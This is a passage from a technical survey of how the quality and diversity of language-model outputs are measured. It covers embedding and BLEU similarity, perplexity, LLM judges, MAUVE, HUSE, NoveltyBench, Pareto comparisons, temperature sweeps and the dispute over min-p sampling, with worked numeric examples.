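Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 25 measures of similarity, from vocabulary to the use of lists. They first asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in what they said and, separately, in how they were written. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators rated it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

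Across all the pairs, the similarity of whole-response embeddings had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. Even BLEU did better on meaning than whole-response embeddings, at 0.538, though differences of this size are uncertain with only 90 pairs. Whether both responses used lists correlated best with the ratings of form, at 0.590.

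They then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. Let D be the average distance between two responses by some measure. They calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where "within" means two responses by one model to the same prompt, "between" means responses by two models to the same prompt, and "random" means any two responses. N is 1 if different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as different as random pairs. For embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101 (random, between and within), so N is 0.905. For BLEU, N is only 0.341. Different models therefore express similar content in different words.

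Embeddings were also misleading about change over time. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from five families fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Repeated answers from a single model, which matter more to a user who asks for several options, became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

No single measure captures all of this, and the usual ones agree only moderately. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored sets of ten responses in three ways, with a language model as judge, with embeddings and with word sequences. Word-sequence scores were near their maximum by the time the judge rated a set 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distances kept rising up to a rating of 5. Word-sequence scores are therefore useful for finding near-copies, but not for ranking sets that already vary a lot.

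### Quality scores can mislead too

Overlap with the input is a poor measure of content preservation because copying the input gets the best score. If a system returns "This heavy vacuum sucks" unchanged, its BLEU score against the input is 100, though it has not done the task. The correct rewrite "This lightweight vacuum is simply effective" shares only the words "this" and "vacuum" with the input, and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero.

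A better content measure removes the words that were supposed to change and then compares meaning, as Lin and colleagues' content score does. Longer texts should be compared sentence by sentence, since a single vector for the whole text can hide a missing or altered detail. Qiu and colleagues' results support this, although they compared responses with each other rather than with an input. When specific facts matter, such as the product under review, a person or a language model can check each one directly.

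Perplexity can be used to measure fluency, but it is mainly useful for finding broken text. Bland and repetitive sentences are easy to predict, so they can score better than good writing. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compared two diffusion models, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct. DiDi-Instruct had the lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, but a language model used to judge the same texts rated MDLM higher in seven and scored the eighth a tie. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible sentences, and perplexity doesn't penalise this repetition.

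Researchers often report perplexity together with token entropy, which measures the variety of words inside each text. Both are calculated for one output at a time and then averaged, so they miss variety between outputs. Amin and colleagues prove that a generator with only two different outputs can achieve any optimal combination of two such averages, because an average only mixes the scores of individual outputs, and mixing the right two is always enough. A system could therefore get excellent scores on both measures by repeating two fluent texts with a rich vocabulary.

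Perplexity values also depend on the model that calculates them, so a cut-off from one study may not suit another. *Seeing the Hivemind* describes 5 as typical of fluent text and values above 1,000 as nearly incoherent, but the human-written texts in Pathak and colleagues' tests scored 24.1.

Language models used as judges can assess more than predictability, but Khalid and colleagues list three biases: they favor long texts, favor texts that resemble their own writing, and score a text higher when the others beside it are worse. To reduce the third bias, Khalid and colleagues shuffled stories from different conditions and submitted them in batches of ten. This stops the judge from scoring each condition only against itself, but an ordinary story may still score higher next to a collapsed one.

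One way to check a judge is to test it on tasks with known answers. Amin and colleagues' judge scored solutions to math and programming problems without access to the answers or tests. It scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones about 91% of the time on GSM8K and 96% on HumanEval. A judge could be less reliable on stories, where there is no answer to check. To rate fluency, the judge should be given only the output, as were the workers who rated naturalness in the data-to-text competition.

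### Counting variety only among acceptable outputs

Shypula and colleagues count an output towards diversity only if it is good enough. They tested this mainly on programs, because a computer can check a program's quality and meaning by running it. They turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks that describe the input but not what to compute, and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test input.

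Effective semantic diversity is the number of different meanings among the valid programs divided by the total number of programs. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and have 12 different meanings among them, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. The 12 invalid programs count only in the denominator.

Models trained on human preferences or with reinforcement learning usually score as less diverse than base models, but this measure reversed that result. They were 2.29 standard deviations lower than base models on embedding diversity but 1.29 higher on effective semantic diversity. Among their valid programs, they repeated themselves more than models trained only on example answers. They still had more effective diversity overall because many more of their programs were valid.

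Shypula and colleagues also define a version that averages over pairs of programs, but its published formula counts a valid and an invalid program as different. Five identical valid programs and five invalid ones therefore score 25/45, or 0.56, the same as ten valid programs split evenly between two meanings. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pair adds nothing to the score if either story has a quality of 0.

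Programs either run or fail, but for most text someone has to choose the quality threshold. Suppose two settings of a generator each produce ten outputs, scored from 1 to 10 for quality. With low noise, the outputs have four different meanings, and the highest scores for each meaning are 9, 9, 8 and 7. With high noise, all ten outputs differ in meaning, and they score 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

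| Minimum quality | Meanings, low noise | Meanings, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 |

High noise wins with a threshold of 5 and loses with a threshold of 7, so a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can pick the winner. The threshold should be based on the intended use. For example, it could be the lowest score at which users would still accept a rewrite.

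Amin and colleagues use a similar measure that also considers how evenly the outputs are spread. A judge reads n outputs, marks V of them as valid, and sorts the valid ones by meaning. The score is

10 × (V/n) × H / log n

where H is the entropy of the shares of the different meanings. Eight valid outputs with eight meanings score 10. Four valid outputs with four meanings and four failures score 10 × ½ × log 4/log 8 = 3.33.

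With this measure, less randomness can mean more diversity. Amin and colleagues lowered MDLM's temperature from 1 to 0.9 and used less precise random numbers, which also makes rare words less likely. The variety of words within each text fell, but for texts generated in 16 steps, the diversity score rose from 6.00 to 7.57. The share of invalid outputs fell from 13.3% to 6.6%, and the valid ones covered more meanings.

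### What should happen to the failures?

Researchers often remove collapsed outputs before calculating the scores. This keeps errors out of the diversity score, but it can make a method look better than it is. If noise ruins 30 of 50 stories and the other 20 average 8 out of 10, the method's quality score is 8 when the failures are removed and 3.2 when each failure counts as zero.

The stories that don't collapse may also be unrepresentative. Suppose noise pushes half of the stories towards unusual plots, and most of these collapse. The remaining stories are mainly those the noise barely affected, so their scores reflect a milder method than the one the developer used. Khalid and colleagues gave this reason for excluding every condition in which at least 40% of the stories collapsed.

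Conditions below that limit can still be misleading. With attention noise, 28% of the ALLaM model's stories collapsed. The Vendi score was 9.51, compared with 7.14 without noise, but average quality was only 2.55 out of 10. Khalid and colleagues told the judge to give collapsed stories zero. If 28% of the scores were zero, the standard deviation would be at least 1.59, but the published figure is 1.24. The average therefore probably leaves out at least some of the collapsed stories. If it leaves out all of them, counting them as zero would lower it to about 1.8.

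Qiu and colleagues also filtered out irrelevant and incomplete responses, and kept only prompts for which every model had at least 30 valid ones. This is reasonable for studying how much good responses resemble each other, but a model that needed 100 attempts to produce 30 valid responses would look no worse than one that needed 30. A comparison of noise levels has to either include the failures in the quality average, as Amin and colleagues' scores do, or report the collapse rate next to the results.

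### Length and the number of outputs

Removing failures also reduces the sample size, which can distort the diversity score. Suppose two models both choose evenly among the same ten meanings, but one produces 32 valid outputs and the other eight. On average, the first expresses 9.7 different meanings and the second 5.7. Dividing these by the number of valid outputs gives scores of 0.30 and 0.71, so the less reliable model looks more than twice as diverse. Shypula and colleagues noticed this problem when they analysed valid programs separately.

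The Vendi score has a similar problem, since it cannot exceed the number of outputs. Khoriaty and colleagues' score falls as outputs are added, even if the set is diverse, because the language model predicts each new response better after reading more of them. Comparisons therefore need the same number of outputs from every system. Using larger sets is not always practical, since people in Tevet and Berant's study struggled to judge sets of more than ten.

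Distinct-n falls as a set of outputs gets longer, even when the writing style stays the same. If a generator picks words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a set of 100 words contains about 95 different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.95. A set of 1,000 words contains about 632 different ones, so distinct-1 drops to 0.63. A common correction, which Shypula and colleagues use, divides the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws of the same length. The corrected score here is 1 for both sets.

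Khoriaty and colleagues instead cut all responses to a prompt to the same length, and dropped the prompt if that length was under 50 bytes. This removed 50 of 200 prompts from one collection and 61 of 100 from another, so their results mostly leave out questions with short answers.

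## What does a single combined score hide?

In Xu and colleagues' story test, adding noise to the plain Qwen model, which had not been trained with noise, raised diversity from 30.9 to 33.4 and lowered quality from 43.7 to 40.5. Whether the combined score improved depends on the kind of average used. The arithmetic mean fell from 37.3 to 36.95, while the harmonic mean, which is 2QD/(Q + D) for quality Q and diversity D, rose from 36.2 to 36.6.

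The two means disagree because the harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever score is lower. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) uses the harmonic mean for this reason when choosing between candidate texts. One more point of quality raises the harmonic mean by about 2D²/(Q + D)², and one more point of diversity raises it by about 2Q²/(Q + D)². At the plain model's scores, a point of diversity therefore counts as much as two points of quality. The noise added 2.5 points of diversity and removed 3.2 points of quality, which is a net gain at that rate but a net loss if the points count equally.

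### The scales matter as much as the formula

There is no particular reason to value a point of diversity the same as a point of quality. Xu and colleagues' embedding-based diversity score and judged quality score both run from 0 to 100, but the Qwen models in this test ranged only from 30.2 to 42.3 on diversity and from 36.1 to 51.0 on quality. Researchers often rescale such scores before combining them. The table shows the means without and with noise under three scalings.

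| Scaling | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 37.3 → 36.95 | 36.2 → 36.6 |
| Divided by the plain model's scores | 1 → 1.004 | 1 → 0.998 |
| Lowest Qwen model = 0, highest = 1 | 0.284 → 0.280 | 0.104 → 0.279 |

Dividing the scores by the plain model's scores reverses both conclusions. Min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, turns a 1% gain in the harmonic mean into a gain of nearly 170%. The other three tests of untrained noise are less ambiguous, since both means rise in all three on the published scales even though quality falls.

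In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) present a system of the same name that searches the web and answers an open-ended question from several viewpoints. They combine quality and diversity into one score by min-max normalising each separately for each question, taking the harmonic mean of the two, and averaging over the questions. They argue that separate scores make it hard to see how well a system balances quality and diversity.

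With min-max normalisation, a system's score depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose Xu and colleagues had left out the original Qwen model, which had the lowest scores on both measures. The plain fine-tuned model would then be lowest on diversity and its noisy version lowest on quality, so both harmonic means would drop to 0 even though the stories were the same.

The choice of diversity measure can also change the ranking. On one set of questions, with the model GPT-OSS-120B and diversity measured by embeddings, asking for each answer independently got a combined score of 0.362, and asking for a new answer each time got 0.165. When Hu and colleagues measured diversity by the share of distinct claims, the scores were 0.362 and 0.368. DIVERGE came first with both measures on every model and dataset, so their main conclusion does not depend on which of the two is used.

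A combined score can hide the fact that two measures of diversity moved in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues, who tested written specifications, also tried G2, a method that steers the model away from repetition. With Qwen3-4B on one set of prompts, G2 raised quality from 6.72 to 7.35 and judged diversity from 2.44 to 2.75, so any average of the two would favour it. But the number of different answers among 20 fell from 10.96 to 5.54.

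Some combined scores cover a range of settings. *Control the Temperature* (2025) plots quality against diversity at several temperatures and reports the area under the curve, counting diversity only among correct outputs. This avoids judging a method by one badly chosen temperature, but very different curves can have the same area. If one system's quality falls steadily from 1 to 0 as diversity rises from 0 to 1, and another's stays at 0.5 throughout, both areas are 0.5, but only the first system can meet a developer's requirement of at least 0.7 quality.

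### Comparing machine text with human text

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measures how closely a system's texts, taken together, resemble human writing, which avoids having to weight quality against diversity. A system can fail by producing text people would not write, such as endless repetition, or by leaving out kinds of text that people do write.

To calculate MAUVE, a program turns thousands of human and machine texts into vectors and sorts the vectors into clusters, 500 by default. Let P be the shares of the human texts in each cluster, and Q the shares of the machine texts. The program mixes them as R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

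(exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R)))

for values of λ between 0 and 1. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if P and Q are identical. The constant c, usually 5, changes the scores but not the order of the systems, so a gap of 0.05 has no fixed meaning.

The largest GPT-2 model scored 0.02 on MAUVE with greedy decoding, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with top-p sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.952 with people's ranking of how human-like the texts were, compared with 0.810 for perplexity.

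A low MAUVE score does not show which kind of failure caused it. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) used news articles about world affairs and sport as the human text and compared them with two sets of articles that stood in for models. One set contained only world news, so it lacked variety. The other was spread evenly over world news, sport, business and technology, so half of it was off-topic. The two sets got almost identical MAUVE scores.

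If each topic forms one cluster, then at λ = ½ the narrow set has KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.29 and KL(P ‖ R) = 0.14, and the off-topic set has the same two values swapped. The two curves are mirror images, so they have the same area.

Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Precision is the share of machine texts that fall in the region covered by human texts, and recall is the share of human texts that fall in the region covered by machine texts. In the simplified example, the narrow set has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, while the off-topic set has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

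*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a follow-up to the original MAUVE paper, discusses contrastive search, a decoding method that avoids words too similar to the preceding text. People rated its output higher than that of top-p sampling, but its MAUVE score was lower, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety. The paper recommends MAUVE only when the goal is to match both the quality and the diversity of human text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that MAUVE could also miss errors at certain positions and sentences in the wrong order, depending on the embedding model.

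MAUVE pools the texts from all prompts, which is a more basic limitation for a developer who wants several outputs for one input. A system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could score close to 1 if its answers to different prompts together looked like human writing.

### Adding the model's probabilities to human ratings

Human raters who see one text at a time cannot detect a lack of variety. Suppose people give 100 different replies to a remark, all equally often, and a chatbot always gives the same one. A rater who sees that reply can only guess whether a person or the chatbot wrote it, just as if the chatbot used all 100 replies equally often. But a rater who knew the chatbot's probabilities could attribute that reply to the chatbot and every other reply to a person. If half of the replies came from people, this rater would be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

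*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a score called HUSE. It describes each text by two numbers: its average log-probability per word under the model, and the average of 20 workers' ratings of how typical it is. A simple classifier then labels each text as human- or machine-written based on the 16 texts with the most similar numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. The repetitive chatbot would ideally score 0.01.

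HUSE can be split into a quality score, HUSE-Q, and a diversity score, HUSE-D. HUSE-Q uses only the human ratings. HUSE-D is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it is low when knowing the model's probabilities makes machine text much easier to recognise. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
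| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Casual conversation | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature halved the headline generator's HUSE score, but it also made the headlines much harder to tell from human ones. An editor who needs one headline per article would still choose the lower temperature. The score fell because the output didn't cover the full range of human headlines, which this editor does not need. The researchers left out beam search because its lack of variety would bring HUSE to about 0, yet beam search is the usual choice in translation.

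HUSE is also hard to apply to a model with noise in its latent code. It uses the probability the model gives each text, which here is an average over every possible draw of the noise and can only be estimated. Each setting of the noise scale would also need up to 4,000 ratings, with 20 for each of 100 human texts and 100 machine texts.

### A score based on an imagined user

*NoveltyBench* bases its combined score on how someone might use a chatbot. The user reads one answer, then asks for another with probability p, called patience, and so on for up to k answers. The utility of the answers is

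(1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

where u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer differs in meaning from all earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't. The factor in front keeps the maximum at 10. The benchmark uses p = 0.8 and k = 10.

Suppose one model gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 9, and another gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 2. Which model wins depends on the user's patience:

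| Patience p | Same good answer | Ten different poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

Something similar happened with real models. Llama-3.2-1B gave an average of 6.74 different answers out of ten and had a utility of 2.81. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B averaged only 2.49 but had nearly the same utility, 2.87. Larger models did better when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as patience rose.

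The imagined user is not very realistic. After each answer, this user stops with probability 20%, whether the answer was excellent or useless. A repeated answer adds nothing to the score even if it is better written, so a version with a quality of 3 followed by one with a quality of 9 counts only as a 3. Scoring for someone who reads all ten answers and keeps the best would require a different formula. *NoveltyBench* acknowledges that it does not establish how much diversity users want. A consistent answer may be preferable when someone asks for the best car to buy, for example.

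### Separate averages can mislead too

Reporting each measure separately doesn't solve every problem. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless system that never rewrites its input. For each sentence, it chooses at random whether to copy it unchanged or return a random sentence in the target style.

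They compared it with two earlier systems, UNMT and DLSM, and with their own, STRAP, on changing sentences between formal and informal English. The table's fifth column is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the three averages before it.

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Mean of averages | Sentence-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
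| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The useless system narrowly beat both earlier systems on the mean of averages. On a second test, imitating Shakespeare, it beat UNMT but not DLSM. The three separate averages also hide the problem, because they make the system look fluent and merely weak on content. Its copies raise the average content score and its random sentences raise the average style score, but hardly any single output scores well on both.

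One method multiplies the style, content and fluency scores for each sentence, then averages the products. Style and fluency count as 0 or 1, so a sentence that fails either gets 0. Suppose two systems each rewrite two sentences, and all the output is fluent. The first system copies one sentence, scoring 0 for style and 1 for content, and replaces the other with a random sentence in the target style, scoring 1 and 0. The second system rewrites one sentence perfectly and gets both style and content wrong in the other. Both systems average 0.5 for style, 0.5 for content and 1 for fluency, but averaging the sentence-level products gives the first system 0 and the second 0.5.

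Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier style-transfer papers and found only three that measured performance this way. The score is strict, because a good sentence can score zero if any one of the automatic measures misjudges it. Even human-written rewrites scored 70.5 on the Shakespeare test, partly because the fluency classifier rejected about a fifth of them.

The sentence-level score can still hide a trade-off. When the researchers switched STRAP from greedy decoding to top-p sampling with p = 0.9, its score fell from 45.5 to 38.3 on the formality test but rose from 8.7 to 13.9 on a harder test, rewriting between Shakespeare's language and that of tweets. Content and fluency got worse in both tests, but on the harder one the share of outputs with the right style rose from 20.3% to 43.2%. The score also doesn't measure diversity, so five identical rewrites of a sentence score the same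 as five different ones of equal quality.

### When is one number enough?

Choosing one system requires weighing quality against diversity, even if nobody writes down a formula. A published formula lets others see the weights and object to them. Hashimoto and colleagues give another argument for a combined score. Researchers often measured quality by having people rate beam-search output, but measured diversity by the model's perplexity on human text, which reflects its full range of probabilities. The model then looked both good and varied, although no single decoding method produced text that was both. A score such as HUSE prevents this because it measures quality and diversity on the same outputs.

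A single number can even be the right measure if it describes what the user will get. Coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is an example. Xu and colleagues estimate it by generating M attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

1 − C(M − c, k)/C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the M are all wrong. With three correct attempts out of ten and k = 5, coverage is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

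Variety raises coverage only when it helps solve the problem. Suppose one system always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 60% of problems. Another gives varied answers, and each attempt at any problem has an independent 30% chance of being right.

| Attempts k | Same answer every time | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 83% |

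Here nobody has to decide how many points of diversity a point of quality is worth, because both affect the same probability. But k has to match the number of attempts the user will make, since the ranking changes between k = 2 and k = 3. The measure is also suitable only if the user can recognise a correct attempt, wrong attempts do little harm, and a second correct answer adds nothing.

A programmer who can run tests on every attempt usually meets these conditions. Stories have no such test. Xu and colleagues report coverage for math and code, but score diversity and quality separately for stories. Amin and colleagues also score the two separately for general text.

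Rewriting can call for either one good output or several different ones. A developer could calculate the chance that at least one of five rewrites has the right style, keeps the content and is fluent. That score would suit a program that checks the five rewrites and shows the user one that passes, but not a program that offers the user a choice, because five copies of one good rewrite would get full marks.

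## How should both sides be reported?

Separate scores for quality and diversity can still leave readers unable to choose between two systems. Suppose system A scores 80 for quality and 30 for diversity, while system B scores 60 and 50. Raising A's temperature until its diversity reaches 50 might lower its quality to 70, which would make A better than B at that level of diversity, or to 50, which would make it worse. Readers can't tell which from the published scores, so they need to see how each system performs at several settings.

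### How a temperature sweep overturned a claimed advance

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison, which they called a "temperature sweep", in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018). They applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to write text and another to distinguish that text from human writing. Researchers hoped GANs would beat ordinary training, in which a model is never trained to continue its own text.

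Early GAN papers supported this hope with a test that measured only quality. Researchers generated the training data with a fixed network with random weights, so they could calculate the probability that network assigned to any new text. The score is the average negative log-probability, and lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
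| Ordinary training, T = 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary training, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary training, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model came last at a temperature of 1, but lowering the temperature put it ahead of every GAN. It scored best at 0.001, where it generated the same sequence over and over.

Caccia and colleagues then plotted quality against diversity at many temperatures. On news text, they measured quality by BLEU against real news and diversity by self-BLEU, which is lower when outputs are more varied. At T = 0.8 the ordinary model scored 0.32 on BLEU and 0.41 on self-BLEU, better on both than LeakGAN's 0.27 and 0.51. SeqGAN scored 0.09 and 0.27, so its output was more varied but much lower in quality, and comparing single points could not show which model was better. Across the range of temperatures, the ordinary model had better quality than the GANs at every level of diversity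 they compared. GAN training had made the output less random, which improves quality much as a lower temperature does.

Unequal tuning cannot explain the result, since Caccia and colleagues tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only a sixth as many of the ordinary model. Two independent studies in 2019 reached the same conclusion. All of these studies used models that are small by today's standards, and they measured diversity across a whole collection of texts instead of among outputs for one input. But the method also applies to a generator widened by noise.

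### A procedure

1. Run the system without the added noise or the wider search.
2. Vary one setting, such as σ, k or T, from a negligible level to a clearly harmful one.
3. Plot diversity against content preservation and, separately, against fluency.
4. Compare systems at equal diversity or at equal quality.
5. Try equally many settings of each system, and choose among them on separate inputs.
6. Give the collapse rate, the number of inputs and outputs, and the uncertainty of each score.
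7. Print the worst outputs.

The run without added noise should use the decoding method users would otherwise get, which for most large language models is ordinary sampling. Noise that adds a lot of variety compared with greedy decoding may add little beyond what sampling already provides.

The trained model should stay the same during the sweep. When Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs at different temperatures, the models adapted, and those trained at higher temperatures ended up less diverse. A system can also have more than one source of variety. One of their GANs drew random noise before writing the first word, so it still produced different texts at a temperature of zero, and the researchers had to reduce the noise as well as the temperature. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) describes the top-k and top-p cut-offs as extremely sensitive to temperature, so a cut-off that works at one temperature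 may fail at another.

Beam size must be a whole number, so varying it gives only a coarse curve. Caccia and colleagues tested a form of stochastic beam search that samples k next words for each of k partial sentences and keeps the k most probable results. (Kool and colleagues use the same name for a different method.) The form Caccia and colleagues tested seemed to offer a better trade-off than temperature, but each step from k = 1 to 2 to 3 changed both quality and diversity sharply. A researcher should therefore plot beam sizes as separate points, and adjust the temperature or noise of the other system until its diversity matches one of them.

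Content and fluency need separate curves because they can fail at different noise levels and call for different remedies. A program can discard an ungrammatical sentence without looking at the input, but it has to compare the output with the input to detect a content error, such as a vacuum cleaner described as a restaurant.

Two systems rarely have exactly the same diversity, but a researcher can often interpolate. Suppose noise gives a content score of 90 at diversity 20 and 70 at diversity 40, while sampling gives 85 at diversity 30. Linear interpolation between the two noise results gives 80 at diversity 30, which is 5 points below sampling. A developer can achieve this 80 by picking one of the two noise levels with equal probability for each input and using it for all of that input's outputs. This works because content and diversity scores are both averages over inputs. A noise level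 in between could do better or worse than this mixture, so it is worth testing too.

The reported uncertainty should reflect the number of inputs as well as the number of outputs. Outputs for the same input tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 outputs from 100 inputs contain less information than 500 outputs from 500 inputs. One way to account for this is to draw 100 inputs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores from their outputs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives a 95% interval.

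Small samples can also miss rare collapses. Khalid and colleagues found no collapsed stories among the 50 that the Jais model wrote with residual noise. But if a method made 5.8% of its stories collapse, a sample of 50 would still contain no collapsed stories one time in 20.

The worst outputs show readers what the failures look like, and sometimes show that a measure is faulty. Caccia and colleagues adjusted a model's temperature until its BLEU score matched that of real news, but its sentences still made little sense. The researcher should pick the examples by a rule fixed in advance, such as the five lowest-scoring outputs at each setting. The researcher should also include a few random outputs, since a faulty measure may give bad text a high score.

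### Which results are beaten on both axes?

Khalid and colleagues' results for Jais allow a small Pareto comparison. Diversity is the Vendi score, quality is a mark out of 10, and the last column gives the average number of story rules, out of seven, that each story broke.

| Method | Diversity | Quality | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, T = 1 | 4.71 | 8.08 | 2.74 |
| High temperature, top-k | 6.37 | 8.18 | 3.18 |
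| High temperature, top-p | 5.87 | 7.95 | 3.18 |
| Residual noise | 7.09 | 6.97 | 3.20 |

Top-k has higher diversity and quality than either top-p or the model without noise. Residual noise has the highest diversity, so no other method beats it on both measures. The Pareto frontier therefore consists of top-k and residual noise, and the choice between them depends on the user. Moving from top-k to residual noise raises the Vendi score by 0.72 and lowers quality by 1.21 points. A test designer with a teacher available to correct the stories might accept that, but someone who plans to use them unedited probably would not.

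Based on the published standard deviations, the quality gap between top-k and residual noise is more than five standard errors. The gap between top-k and the model without noise is 0.10 points, well under one standard error, so it is safer to say that top-k added diversity at about the same quality. Each Vendi score is a single number for 50 stories, with no published uncertainty.

The frontier also depends on which measures, methods and noise levels are compared. If broken rules count as a third measure, the model without noise returns to the frontier because it broke the fewest, although the study's overall test found no significant difference between the methods on this measure for Jais. Attention noise, with a diversity of 7.44 and a quality of 6.58, would also join the frontier, but 4% of its stories collapsed. Weaker residual noise, for which Khalid and colleagues give no results, might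 also match or beat top-k.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers sometimes summarise a frontier by its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area containing every combination of diversity and quality that at least one result matches or beats, bounded below by a chosen reference point. With three measures, it is a volume.

Take a reference point with a diversity of 1, the lowest possible Vendi score, and a quality of 0. Top-k alone covers a rectangle of (6.37 − 1) × 8.18 = 43.9. Residual noise adds a strip to the right of it, (7.09 − 6.37) × 6.97 = 5.0, for a total of 48.9. Other reference points give different answers:

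| Reference point (diversity, quality) | Top-k alone | Residual noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 43.9 | 42.4 | 48.9 |
| (4.71, 0) | 13.6 | 16.6 | 18.6 |
| (4.71, 6.97) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Top-k covers more area than residual noise with the first reference point. Residual noise covers more with the second, which uses the diversity of the model without noise. The third uses the lowest diversity and the lowest quality in the table. Residual noise covers no area with this point because it has the lowest quality.

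Hypervolume has one advantage over averages of quality and diversity. Multiplying a scale by 10 multiplies every area by 10, so the ranking stays the same as long as the reference point moves with the scale. But testing more settings can only enlarge the area, so a system tested at 20 settings has an edge over an equally good one tested at five. Anyone who publishes a hypervolume should therefore give the reference point and the number of settings, and show the curve. The same goes for the area under the temperature curve, which Caccia and colleagues suggest for anyone who needs a single number.

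### The dispute over min-p sampling

The recent argument about min-p sampling shows how much these details matter. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows should continue with "light". At a temperature of 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 3.44%, so min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and the probability of "light" rises to 80.9%. Top-p sampling keeps many more words, so "light" rises only to 38.2%.

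Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support the claim.

#### The human ratings

In the original study, 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, at three temperatures and with a strict and a loose cut-off. The paper reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings, and based this on one statistical test that pooled all the ratings.

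Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out the ratings for ordinary sampling, a third of the data. They also objected to the strict top-p cut-off of p = 0.1, which removes nearly all variety. At that setting, top-p scored only about 2 for diversity, against 6 to 8 for min-p. Pooling the data let these lopsided comparisons influence the overall result.

They therefore tested the loose settings separately, comparing min-p with two other methods on two measures at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons. Only one of the five remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.

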